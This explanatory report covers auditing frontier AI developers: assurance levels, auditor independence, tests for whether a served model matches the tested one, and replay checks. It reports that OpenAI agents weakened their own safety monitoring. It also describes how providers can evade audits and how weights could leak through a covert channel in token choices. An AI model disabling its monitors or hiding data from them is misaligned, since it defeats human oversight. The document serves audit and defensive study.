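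The state laws could cover some of these claims indirectly, because they require a developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework that S will screen all traffic, switching S off breaks that promise, and an Illinois auditor would have good reason to ask for proof that S stayed on. An auditor has very little to check if the company promises only "appropriate safeguards". Demanding auditors may therefore give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless regulators insist on promises specific enough to test.

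### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and contributors from many organisations proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether or not it favours the company. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of frontier developers.

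| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of chip use; staff interviews | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; selective reporting of test results |
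| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and internal processes; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; signed statements from chips; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training or inference jobs |

The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the parts examined are typical of the rest. Such an audit can find mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to find fraud, so it is poorly suited to a covert adversary. An AAL-3 auditor would catch most corner-cutting. But Brundage and colleagues think that people who are convinced the company will exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 should work even against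 a well-resourced prover with a strong motive to cheat.

In the example, an AAL-1 auditor could report that M passed T over three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor would also compare the tested model with the one in service, using statistical signatures of their outputs, and examine samples of the logs. Checking the claim that nothing else ran would require at least AAL-3, where an auditor might confirm that no undisclosed training runs exceeded an agreed size. Ruling out smaller jobs would require AAL-4.

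Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

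None of these regimes comes near AAL-3 on this scale. SB 53 and RAISE fall below AAL-1 because neither requires a third-party check. A company could probably satisfy the accord with an AAL-1 audit, or possibly with less, because the accord specifies so little. The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in covering the company's behavior as well as one model's capabilities, but it would fall short of that level without technical tests. The Commission could reach AAL-1 with ordinary queries to a model and approach AAL-2 if it used its power to demand deeper access.

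Cost helps explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is thus about the price of one AAL-2 audit. A company that skipped its audit might save nearly as much as it lost to a first fine, though the fine for a repeat offence is larger.

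### Auditor independence and standards

The accord requires an independent auditor, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it leaves a critical gap by not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the auditor requirement with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an assessment of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the auditors' work.

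Desai heads Schellman, which, as the article acknowledges, sells accredited AI audits. The company would probably gain business if accreditation became compulsory, which is a reason to be careful about the remedy. But the gap is plain from the accord's wording, and Brundage and colleagues raised many of the same concerns eight months before the signing. They are not entirely disinterested either, since several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

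Brundage and colleagues worry most that a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%, but such a limit is hard to apply when there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

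Strict rules could also leave too few auditors. Many people with the necessary expertise hold shares in frontier companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees could do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors. This seems a reasonable compromise for AAL-1, where the main danger is an honest mistake. It is harder to defend if the audit has to persuade a rival company or government.

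A less obvious disagreement is over who should set the terms of an audit. Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, drawing on decades of practice in financial and security auditing. Brundage and colleagues also want standard criteria, but they note that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set yet exists for frontier AI. They want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and widen their enquiries as problems emerge. In the example, a fixed checklist might include a test of S but not a check on whether some customers bypass it. An auditor free to widen the enquiry could check this, but two such auditors might reach conclusions that can't be compared.

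Institutions to settle these questions are only beginning to appear. Brundage and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal and supervises the auditors of listed companies. California plans a registry of AI auditors, and Oregon's governor has ordered officials to draw up criteria for third-party reviews, according to TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026). In the private sector, an accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company have combined a standard examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai welcomes this but cautions that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

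### The case for starting with procedures

Auditors can start checking procedures now. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, so a law requiring proof of everything a company ran would need evidence that no auditor can yet supply. Voluntary audits can also start sooner than compulsory ones. Under the December timetable, the accord's signatories will hire auditors a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

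Procedural audits are also useful in themselves. Some safeguards fail because nobody was responsible for them, and interviews can reveal this without new technology. When an auditor asks who can switch S off, who must approve that and where the system records it, the company will often create missing records that later auditors will need. Knowing how a company makes decisions also helps later auditors judge how far to trust its other evidence.

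The risk is that companies and governments will do only what current laws and accords ask. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. A signatory to the accord could also drop its auditor without breaking any law. And because AI systems change so often, the conclusions of an annual review may be accurate at the time but misleading within days or weeks.

Starting with procedures is therefore sensible if the auditor's report states clearly what it did not examine and the company preserves evidence for stricter checks later. The company in the example could start sending an auditor a daily hash of its logs now, even before anyone has a good way to check the logs themselves. This would take little effort, and auditors could later detect any changes made to the logs after they were hashed. Neither the accord's reported wording nor the December deadlines include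 this step.

### The United States and China

Agreements between the two leading AI powers are at a much earlier stage. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

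Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. No agreed text therefore defines a violation or provides for verification. Compliance would also be especially hard to verify, because the computers involved would be among those each military most wants to keep secret.

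An earlier summit, in September, produced a little more structure. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither could use it to check the other's account of what happened.

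Brundage and colleagues think that verifying shared US–Chinese safety standards may eventually require AAL-4. At that level, they envisage several independently selected audit teams, inspections at short notice and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Auditors might need security clearances and might have to come from more than one country. The two governments would have to agree on the auditors and what they could see before inspections began.

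## Whether the deployed system is the one that was tested

Suppose an auditor tested a model in March and it passed. By June the company may have updated the model, compressed it to save money or changed the software around it, often without meaning to mislead anyone. The March result may then no longer apply to the system customers use.

### What has to match

Users interact with a whole system, and the same weights can behave quite differently with other instructions, tools or filters around them, so an auditor has to compare more than the weights. For a given test T, a deployed system corresponds to the tested one if every component that could change the result of T is identical in both, or differs only in ways that the auditor and the company agreed in advance to ignore. They have to agree in advance because a company that has already changed something can nearly always argue that the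 change was harmless.

| Component | What it is | How a change could undo a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Further training weakens refusals |
| Numerical precision | How many binary digits store each weight | Coarser rounding alters some answers |
| System prompt and settings | Standing instructions added to every conversation; how much randomness goes into picking tokens | The model follows different rules |
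| Routing | Rules that decide which model gets a request | Some users reach an untested model |
| Tools | Search engines, code runners and other software the model can use | The model gains abilities or loses access to current facts |
| Filters and monitors | Software that screens requests and replies, or watches what the model does | Harmful replies reach users |

Hashing all of these at the time of the test would expose later changes to the files, but wouldn't show which files the chips loaded. To learn that, the auditor needs evidence from the running service, such as its answers, a recomputation of logged replies or an attestation from the hardware.

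Auditors need to take particular care with routing because a company may use it as a safeguard. Techdirt wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 dropped users to another model if it flagged them as people who might do something bad. An auditor who sends dangerous requests to such a service is partly testing the fallback model and may learn little about how the main one would respond. The result is still valid for the service as a whole, as long as ordinary users get the same routing.

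### Compressed copies, small updates and other interfaces

Providers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which engineers call quantization. The compressed copy needs less memory and usually runs faster. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that compressing a 70-billion-weight Llama model to eight bits per weight barely changed its score on a broad test of knowledge, from 78.2% to 77.8%. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

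Versions of a model are much easier to tell apart by their internal numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) measures the total difference between the raw scores that two versions give to every possible next token. For a small Llama model, running the same weights in batches of different sizes produced a difference of about 4, which is ordinary rounding noise, while compressing the model to eight bits produced a difference of at least 3,499. An outsider can use this method only if the provider returns the scores.

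Whether the compressed copy corresponds to the original therefore depends on what the test T measures. If T measures general knowledge, the parties could reasonably agree to ignore a loss of less than half a percentage point. But knowledge scores don't show whether refusals have changed, and Cai and colleagues warn that compression might affect safety, so the same allowance wouldn't be justified if T measures refusals. The straightforward solution is to run T on the copy the company intends to serve.

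Even a small update can measurably change a model. Pal and colleagues trained the same Llama model for a single step on a single text, and the scores moved by at least 471, over a hundred times the rounding noise. The effects can also extend beyond the subject of the update. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 samples of code and could then detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. Ansari cites research in which fine-tuning disabled a model's safety guardrails.

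Strictly, after any update the deployed system is no longer the one that was tested. A company that updates its system every week can't repeat a three-week audit each time, so the parties need a rule for retesting. They might agree on a short version of the audit after every update and the full version a few times a year. A changed hash is a good trigger for a retest, but it doesn't show whether the update was trivial or drastic.

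The remaining hard case is one model used in two different systems. Companies commonly offer a model both in a chat app and through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send it requests. The weights may be identical while the system prompt, tools and filters differ. A test result from one system applies to the other only if these differences don't affect the test. An arithmetic score might apply to both, but a refusal rate might not, since the app may have a filter that the API lacks.

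### Telling models apart by their answers

An outsider with no access to the weights can only send prompts and read replies. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so one reply is little evidence of which model wrote it, but a few hundred replies show which kinds of reply the model tends to give. Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test that compares the service's replies with a trusted set, taken either from a copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. In the example, the auditor could save a few hundred of M's replies while running T and use them for comparison in June.

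In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. To compare two replies to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token. Let *A* be the average similarity of two trusted replies, *B* that of two replies from the service, and *C* that of one reply from each. The test measures

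*A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If one model wrote all the replies, those from different sources resemble each other as much as those from the same source, and the result is close to zero. To set a threshold for suspicion, the auditor can randomly shuffle all the replies into two piles many times, recalculating the result each time. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the false alarm rate stays at about 5%.

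With 250 replies from each source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark (a hidden pattern that identifies the model's text). It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of swaps between close relatives in the Llama family.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. Using a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, they found that 11 services gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results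 before publication. Anyone can rerun the test with the published code.

Cai and colleagues examined whether such tests work when a provider is trying to avoid detection. The test of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when the provider used a compressed copy for only a fifth of its replies. Simpler methods also failed. Asking models about themselves was unreliable because they rarely gave correct answers about their own size or compression, and a line in the system prompt could usually make them claim another identity. Across 100 queries with the randomness switched off, replies from commercial services never matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copies word for word.

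They had more success with the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, which change even when the model is compressed. But the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to disclose the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed disclosed none, and the others gave at most the top 20 for each token.

### Audits of providers and resellers in 2026

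Much recent work is designed to avoid accusing honest providers. A provider may add its own system prompt, adjust the randomness or discourage repetition, usually without documenting it. These choices change the model's replies but not its weights, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) and *AgentProv* (2026) both warn that they can look like substitution. *AgentProv* addresses this by comparing which tools a model selects, which depends much less on the system prompt. In its developers' tests, it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions.

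TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) takes another approach, for models with public weights. The auditor runs the claimed model on each reply to calculate how improbable the text is under that model. An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower this score somewhat across all replies, so the auditor first corrects for the overall shift. If the provider has substituted another model, individual replies remain improbable after the correction. The auditor counts these and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

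On 26 services that appeared honest, the *API-TAIL* method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of replies, the median chance of detection was 99% across 16 combinations of models and settings. In the short-reply part of the study, the test of Gao and colleagues, recalibrated to tolerate the same variation among honest services, never detected 10% substitution. However, even with 400 requests, the *API-TAIL* method did not detect 10% substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, as served by its developer.

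Closed models need another method, because outsiders have no copy to run. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which ones they answer correctly, and compares the suspect service's answers with those from the developer's own API. In its trials, it detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest services.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, built on this idea to audit 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose 25 questions per model that the real model answered reliably and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official service's. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged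 the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the sample wasn't random. The audit therefore suggests that cheap resellers are riskier but doesn't establish it.

Some individual results are harder to explain away. One reseller's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of answers right while the official service got them all right, and the gap was almost as large when Wu and colleagues retested it 11 to 18 days later. But seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model they retested gained or lost a flag, so one audit is weak evidence about a service's usual behaviour.

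Wu and colleagues also examined parts of the service other than the model. In the first round, four resellers returned requests to use tools even though the customer had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra tokens were hidden instructions, which would amount to a different system prompt, or a difference in accounting.

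| Test | What the auditor needs | Replies from the service | False alarms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A copy of the model, or earlier replies | About 250 | 5% by design | 77% (median) for compression or watermarking |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | At most 6.9% | 99% (median) for 10% substitution; none for one substitute |
| Wu and colleagues | The developer's official service | 125 | None in simulations | For 10% substitution, 94% with Haiku in place of Opus; none with Luna in place of Astra |

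Wu and colleagues' figures come from mixing real answers from a flagship model with those from two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They call the figures optimistic because they had used answers from the same cheaper models to choose the questions.

An auditor checking a reseller can compare its service with the developer's official one. If the company in the example had developed M itself, it would control both the suspect service and the reference, so the auditor's only independent standard would be the replies saved on the day of the test.

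### What outside tests miss

These tests are good at detecting a provider that substitutes a clearly different model for a tenth or more of its traffic. They would mostly miss one that sends a thousandth of its traffic to a cheaper model, because the auditor sees only the replies to its own requests. If the provider chose requests at random, an audit of 200 requests would have an 18% chance of receiving even one substitute reply, and one odd reply would rarely be enough to raise an alarm. If it chose users instead, an auditor with a single account would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them.

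A provider that recognizes an auditor can behave well during the audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate a stronger one closely enough to pass tests based on its replies. It also notes that misconfiguration, cost-cutting and deception can all lead to substitution, and the replies alone don't reveal the cause. *DiFR* (2025) points out that such tests compare overall patterns and don't verify individual replies, whereas a verifier who knows the random numbers used to generate a reply can check that reply itself.

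Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object to outside tests more generally. They distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as token probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it |
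| White-box | Examine, copy and retrain the model freely |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results |

No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box testing depends on guessing where the failures are. Casper and colleagues say this kind of testing has proved unreliable at finding unusual failures, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently and use fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from examining the parts of a system separately. If the product refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether M refused or S stopped the reply, and so doesn't know what would happen if S failed.

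*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because a minimum need not be sufficient. But the 2024 paper goes too far in saying that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the provider treats the auditor like everyone else.

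An auditor could examine all of a model's weights in a secure room and still not know whether customers are being served that model, so a rigorous audit also needs evidence from the live service.

### Safeguards that have to run every time

M's weights stay the same until someone replaces them, but a safeguard such as S has to work on every request. It can fail for an hour, for one customer or for one phrasing of a question. A test on one day shows that S can work, but not that it worked all day on all traffic, as the company claims.

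If an engineer switches S off for an hour, a single spot check at a random time that day has about a 4% chance of falling within that hour. With 24 random checks, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. These are the chances of detecting the outage only if each check reliably shows whether S is on and the outage affects the auditor's account.

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 concerned whether researchers had tested the same system that the public used. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of seven chatbots'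 answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

Both statements could be true. The answers might be comparable because the safeguards were active in both places or in neither, or because they made little difference. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is correct from the answers alone, but a record of which safeguards ran on each request would show it.

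Web search shows how a safeguard can depend on the interface. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic explained that Claude doesn't automatically know about recent events but can look them up when web search is enabled. The company used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude would search when it should. Good results wouldn't help people using an app whose developer has left web search off.

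NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four supplied lists of candidates after two or three prompts. An auditor who stopped at the first reply would have passed all five. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

Random samples of real conversations may contain too few relevant cases to check whether the deployed system is the one that was tested. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. At that rate, a random sample of 3,200 conversations would probably include none. The auditor would do better to search the logs for such requests or send some to the deployed system.

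AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, add a further difficulty because they may be able to interfere with their own monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An auditor should therefore ask whether the monitor works and whether the agents can alter it or its records. The records should be kept where the agents can't reach them.

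Even the claim "S was on" can mean different things. Ansari describes how four large providers arrange their filters. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure. Anthropic screens traffic on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers can call before or after using a model, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm. Where customers control the filter, a provider can truthfully say that it was available all day even if many customers never used it. The claim has to specify the interface, the settings and who could change them.

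The company would give better evidence for its claim if its committed log recorded, for every request, which version of S ran and its verdict. The auditor could check that there are as many verdicts as replies, then rerun S on a random sample of the logged text and compare the results. The company could still invent verdicts for text that S never screened, but the auditor might catch this in the sample if S would have blocked some of that text.

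### What providers already log

An auditor could start with records that already exist. Ansari reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented about their services in May 2026, and found that the companies record a good deal about each request.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in and out, including cached tokens and those spent on hidden reasoning | How much work the customer paid for | Whether the counts are true, and which model did the work |
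| Region that handled the request | Where the request went | Which chips did the work |
| Customer's account and access history | Who used the service | Whether the provider left anything out |
| Signatures on reasoning or tool use (Anthropic and Google) | That the provider's own system produced the text and nobody altered it | Which weights produced it; outsiders can't check the signatures |
| Results of model evaluations | What a test found, according to whoever ran it | Whether the result is genuine, since nobody signs it |

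Records of which region handled each request can help an auditor find carelessness. If the company's policy requires European customers' requests to stay in Europe, these records should reveal routine breaches. But a company that wants to deceive can write false records, and none of the four providers issues a certificate that ties a reply to the weights that produced it.

The records also don't last. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. Google keeps similar records for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An auditor who came once a year, as the Illinois law will require, would find most of the year's records gone. Daily hashes wouldn't help with the deleted records, because a hash can confirm a record is genuine only if the record still exists.

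Keeping every record for a year would be expensive and would expose customers' conversations for longer. The company could instead commit to each day's log, let the auditor pick 3,200 records from it at random, and keep only those until the audit. Over a year that comes to about 1.2 million conversations, a small fraction of the traffic of a service that answers ten million requests a day. The sample would leave out customers whose contracts forbid storage, so the company would have to exclude them from its claim or find another way to check their traffic.

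## Whether recorded outputs can be reproduced exactly

Once the company in the example has committed to a log of the day's requests and replies, an auditor needs to check whether M produced the replies. The most direct way is recomputation, which researchers also call replay. The auditor picks some records at random, runs the same computation again and compares the results. A language model's numbers can change slightly from one run to the next, even for the same request, so the auditor has to know whether a small difference is normal variation or a sign that M didn't produce the reply.

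### How an auditor replays a reply

Besides the text, the log has to contain the seed, which is the starting number for the formula that generates the software's random-looking numbers. The software uses these numbers to pick tokens partly at random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. One common method adds one of these numbers to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the software should have picked.

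Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a replay along these lines:

1. The company logs each request and reply with its seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. The auditor picks records at random, in a way that nobody running the service can predict.
3. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model reads the request and the logged reply together, and calculates the scores for the next token at every position.
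4. The server adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that should have come next at each position.
5. The auditor compares these tokens with the logged ones and investigates large differences.

The server reads the logged reply instead of writing a new one because a single different token would change everything after it. If one version begins "the cat sat on" and the other "the cat sat beside", comparing the rest is pointless. Reading is also faster, because a model can process a finished text in one pass (prefill) but has to write a reply one token at a time (decode). Rinberg and colleagues put the speed advantage of prefill at three to ten times.

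A stricter auditor can also compare the model's internal numbers, which reveal differences too small to change a token.

### Why the same request can give different numbers

Chips store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Both orders are valid, but they give different totals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should sum to zero produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

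A GPU divides each long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums, so the order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. The resulting rounding differences are tiny and seldom change a token. But when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is picked, and the rest of the reply then follows from different text. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, because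 an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Some of this variation is truly random. In an atomic addition, many cores add their results to one shared total as soon as each is ready. Every result is included, but the order depends on which core finishes first, which nobody can control. If a service uses atomic additions, an auditor may fail to reproduce its numbers even on the same chip. Thinking Machines found that the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels (the small programs that carry out single steps on a GPU) that unpack weights stored as integers. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights gave identical results on every run with one such kernel and results that varied between runs with another.

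The remaining variation is deterministic, and much of it comes from the effect of batch size on rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see, so the results seem to vary at random. An auditor who knows the batch size can repeat the calculation and get the same bits, provided the software version and type of chip also match. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) summarizes experiments which found that three successive generations of NVIDIA chips keep 24, 25 and 26 bits while adding.

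Conditions other than batch size also change while a service is running. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that servers split long prompts into chunks and reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same text. They tested vLLM, a widely used serving program, with a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They found that 177 of 296 comparisons matched in every bit when only the batch varied, but only 53 of 384 did when they compared decode with prefill.

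The quick replay described above processes the whole reply in one pass (prefill), whereas the company's server generated it token by token (decode). With ordinary software, the two computations seldom match bit for bit, even when the company is honest. An auditor who wants an exact match generally has to repeat the computation token by token and give up the speed advantage.

### What near matches leave open

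An auditor who can't reproduce a reply exactly has to accept small differences, and a dishonest prover can exploit them. It could alter its software to do something extra and attribute the changed numbers to rounding. It could run undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. It could also use the choice between nearly tied tokens as a covert channel, sending hidden information to someone outside in replies that look normal. In each case the prover can correctly say that honest machines produce such differences too.

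*DiFR* deals with this by measuring the size of each difference. Suppose the replay picks token *v* where the log has token *c*. Each has a total score *z*, made up of the model's own score and the random number from the seed, and the difference is

*d* = *z*(*v*) − *z*(*c*).

The value of *d* is zero if the tokens are the same, small if they were nearly tied, and large if the model was very unlikely to pick the logged token. The auditor averages *d* over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

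Knowing the seed makes this a powerful test. In the *DiFR* experiments, which used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. About 300 tokens, less than one typical reply, were enough to detect almost without error that the weights had been compressed to four bits. Gao and colleagues' test, which works without a seed, needs hundreds of replies. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the results that the model stores as it reads were compressed, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

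The test was weaker when the auditor's equipment differed from the provider's. For the model with 30 billion weights, when the researchers pooled honest runs from two kinds of chip, the basic test could no longer detect a slight increase in the randomness setting, from 1.0 to 1.1. With matching chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The researchers also left one honest serving program out of the pool for this model, because its results differed from the others by about as much as compressing the stored results did. Any tolerance-based test requires someone to decide which differences count as honest.

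A companion method in *DiFR* compares the model's internal activations. The provider multiplies thousands of these values by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint, then logs it. Two tokens are then enough to detect four-bit weights. However, a provider could compute valid fingerprints for text that M never wrote, so the method can show that the right model processed the text but not that it chose those tokens. It is still useful against a company that wants to save money, because producing the fingerprints requires running the full model.

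Honest providers also have reasons to want such tests. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from picking the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### How much can leak through the tolerance

Rinberg and colleagues studied the most valuable use of the covert channel, in which an intruder who controls a company's server sends out the model's weights hidden in ordinary replies. They counted how many tokens the replay would accept at each position. If it would accept *n* tokens, the intruder's choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, so one acceptable token allows no bits, two allow one, and eight allow three. Adding this up over a reply gives an upper limit on how much information the intruder can hide in it by any method.

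In tests on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, most positions in the output allowed only one token. For the largest model, the checks limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the data they could otherwise send, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. At that rate, stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the company might have noticed, or the model might be out of date. But the intruder could still send up to five gigabytes a day, far more than they would need for a password or a set of test results.

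These figures assume that the log is trustworthy, that the intruder can't predict the sample, and that information can leave only through the replies. These assumptions are reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder. In an audit by a rival state, the company or government under suspicion would keep the log, so the verifier would need independent evidence, such as data from a network tap, that the log matched what left the building.

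False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest traffic from four models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed on replay, but 41% to 87% of replies contained at least one that did, so a rule requiring identical tokens would reject all of those honest replies. They also tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous under the method of Rinberg and colleagues, and it gave a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 replies.

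Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose accumulating evidence across replies. They first measure how often honest replies contain differences of various sizes, then raise an alarm only if a service persistently exceeds those rates. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to about 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The method caught every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. It missed some very slow leaks by attackers who knew the seed. Better statistics can shrink the covert channel but can't eliminate it while honest replays differ.

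### Cankaya's exact replays

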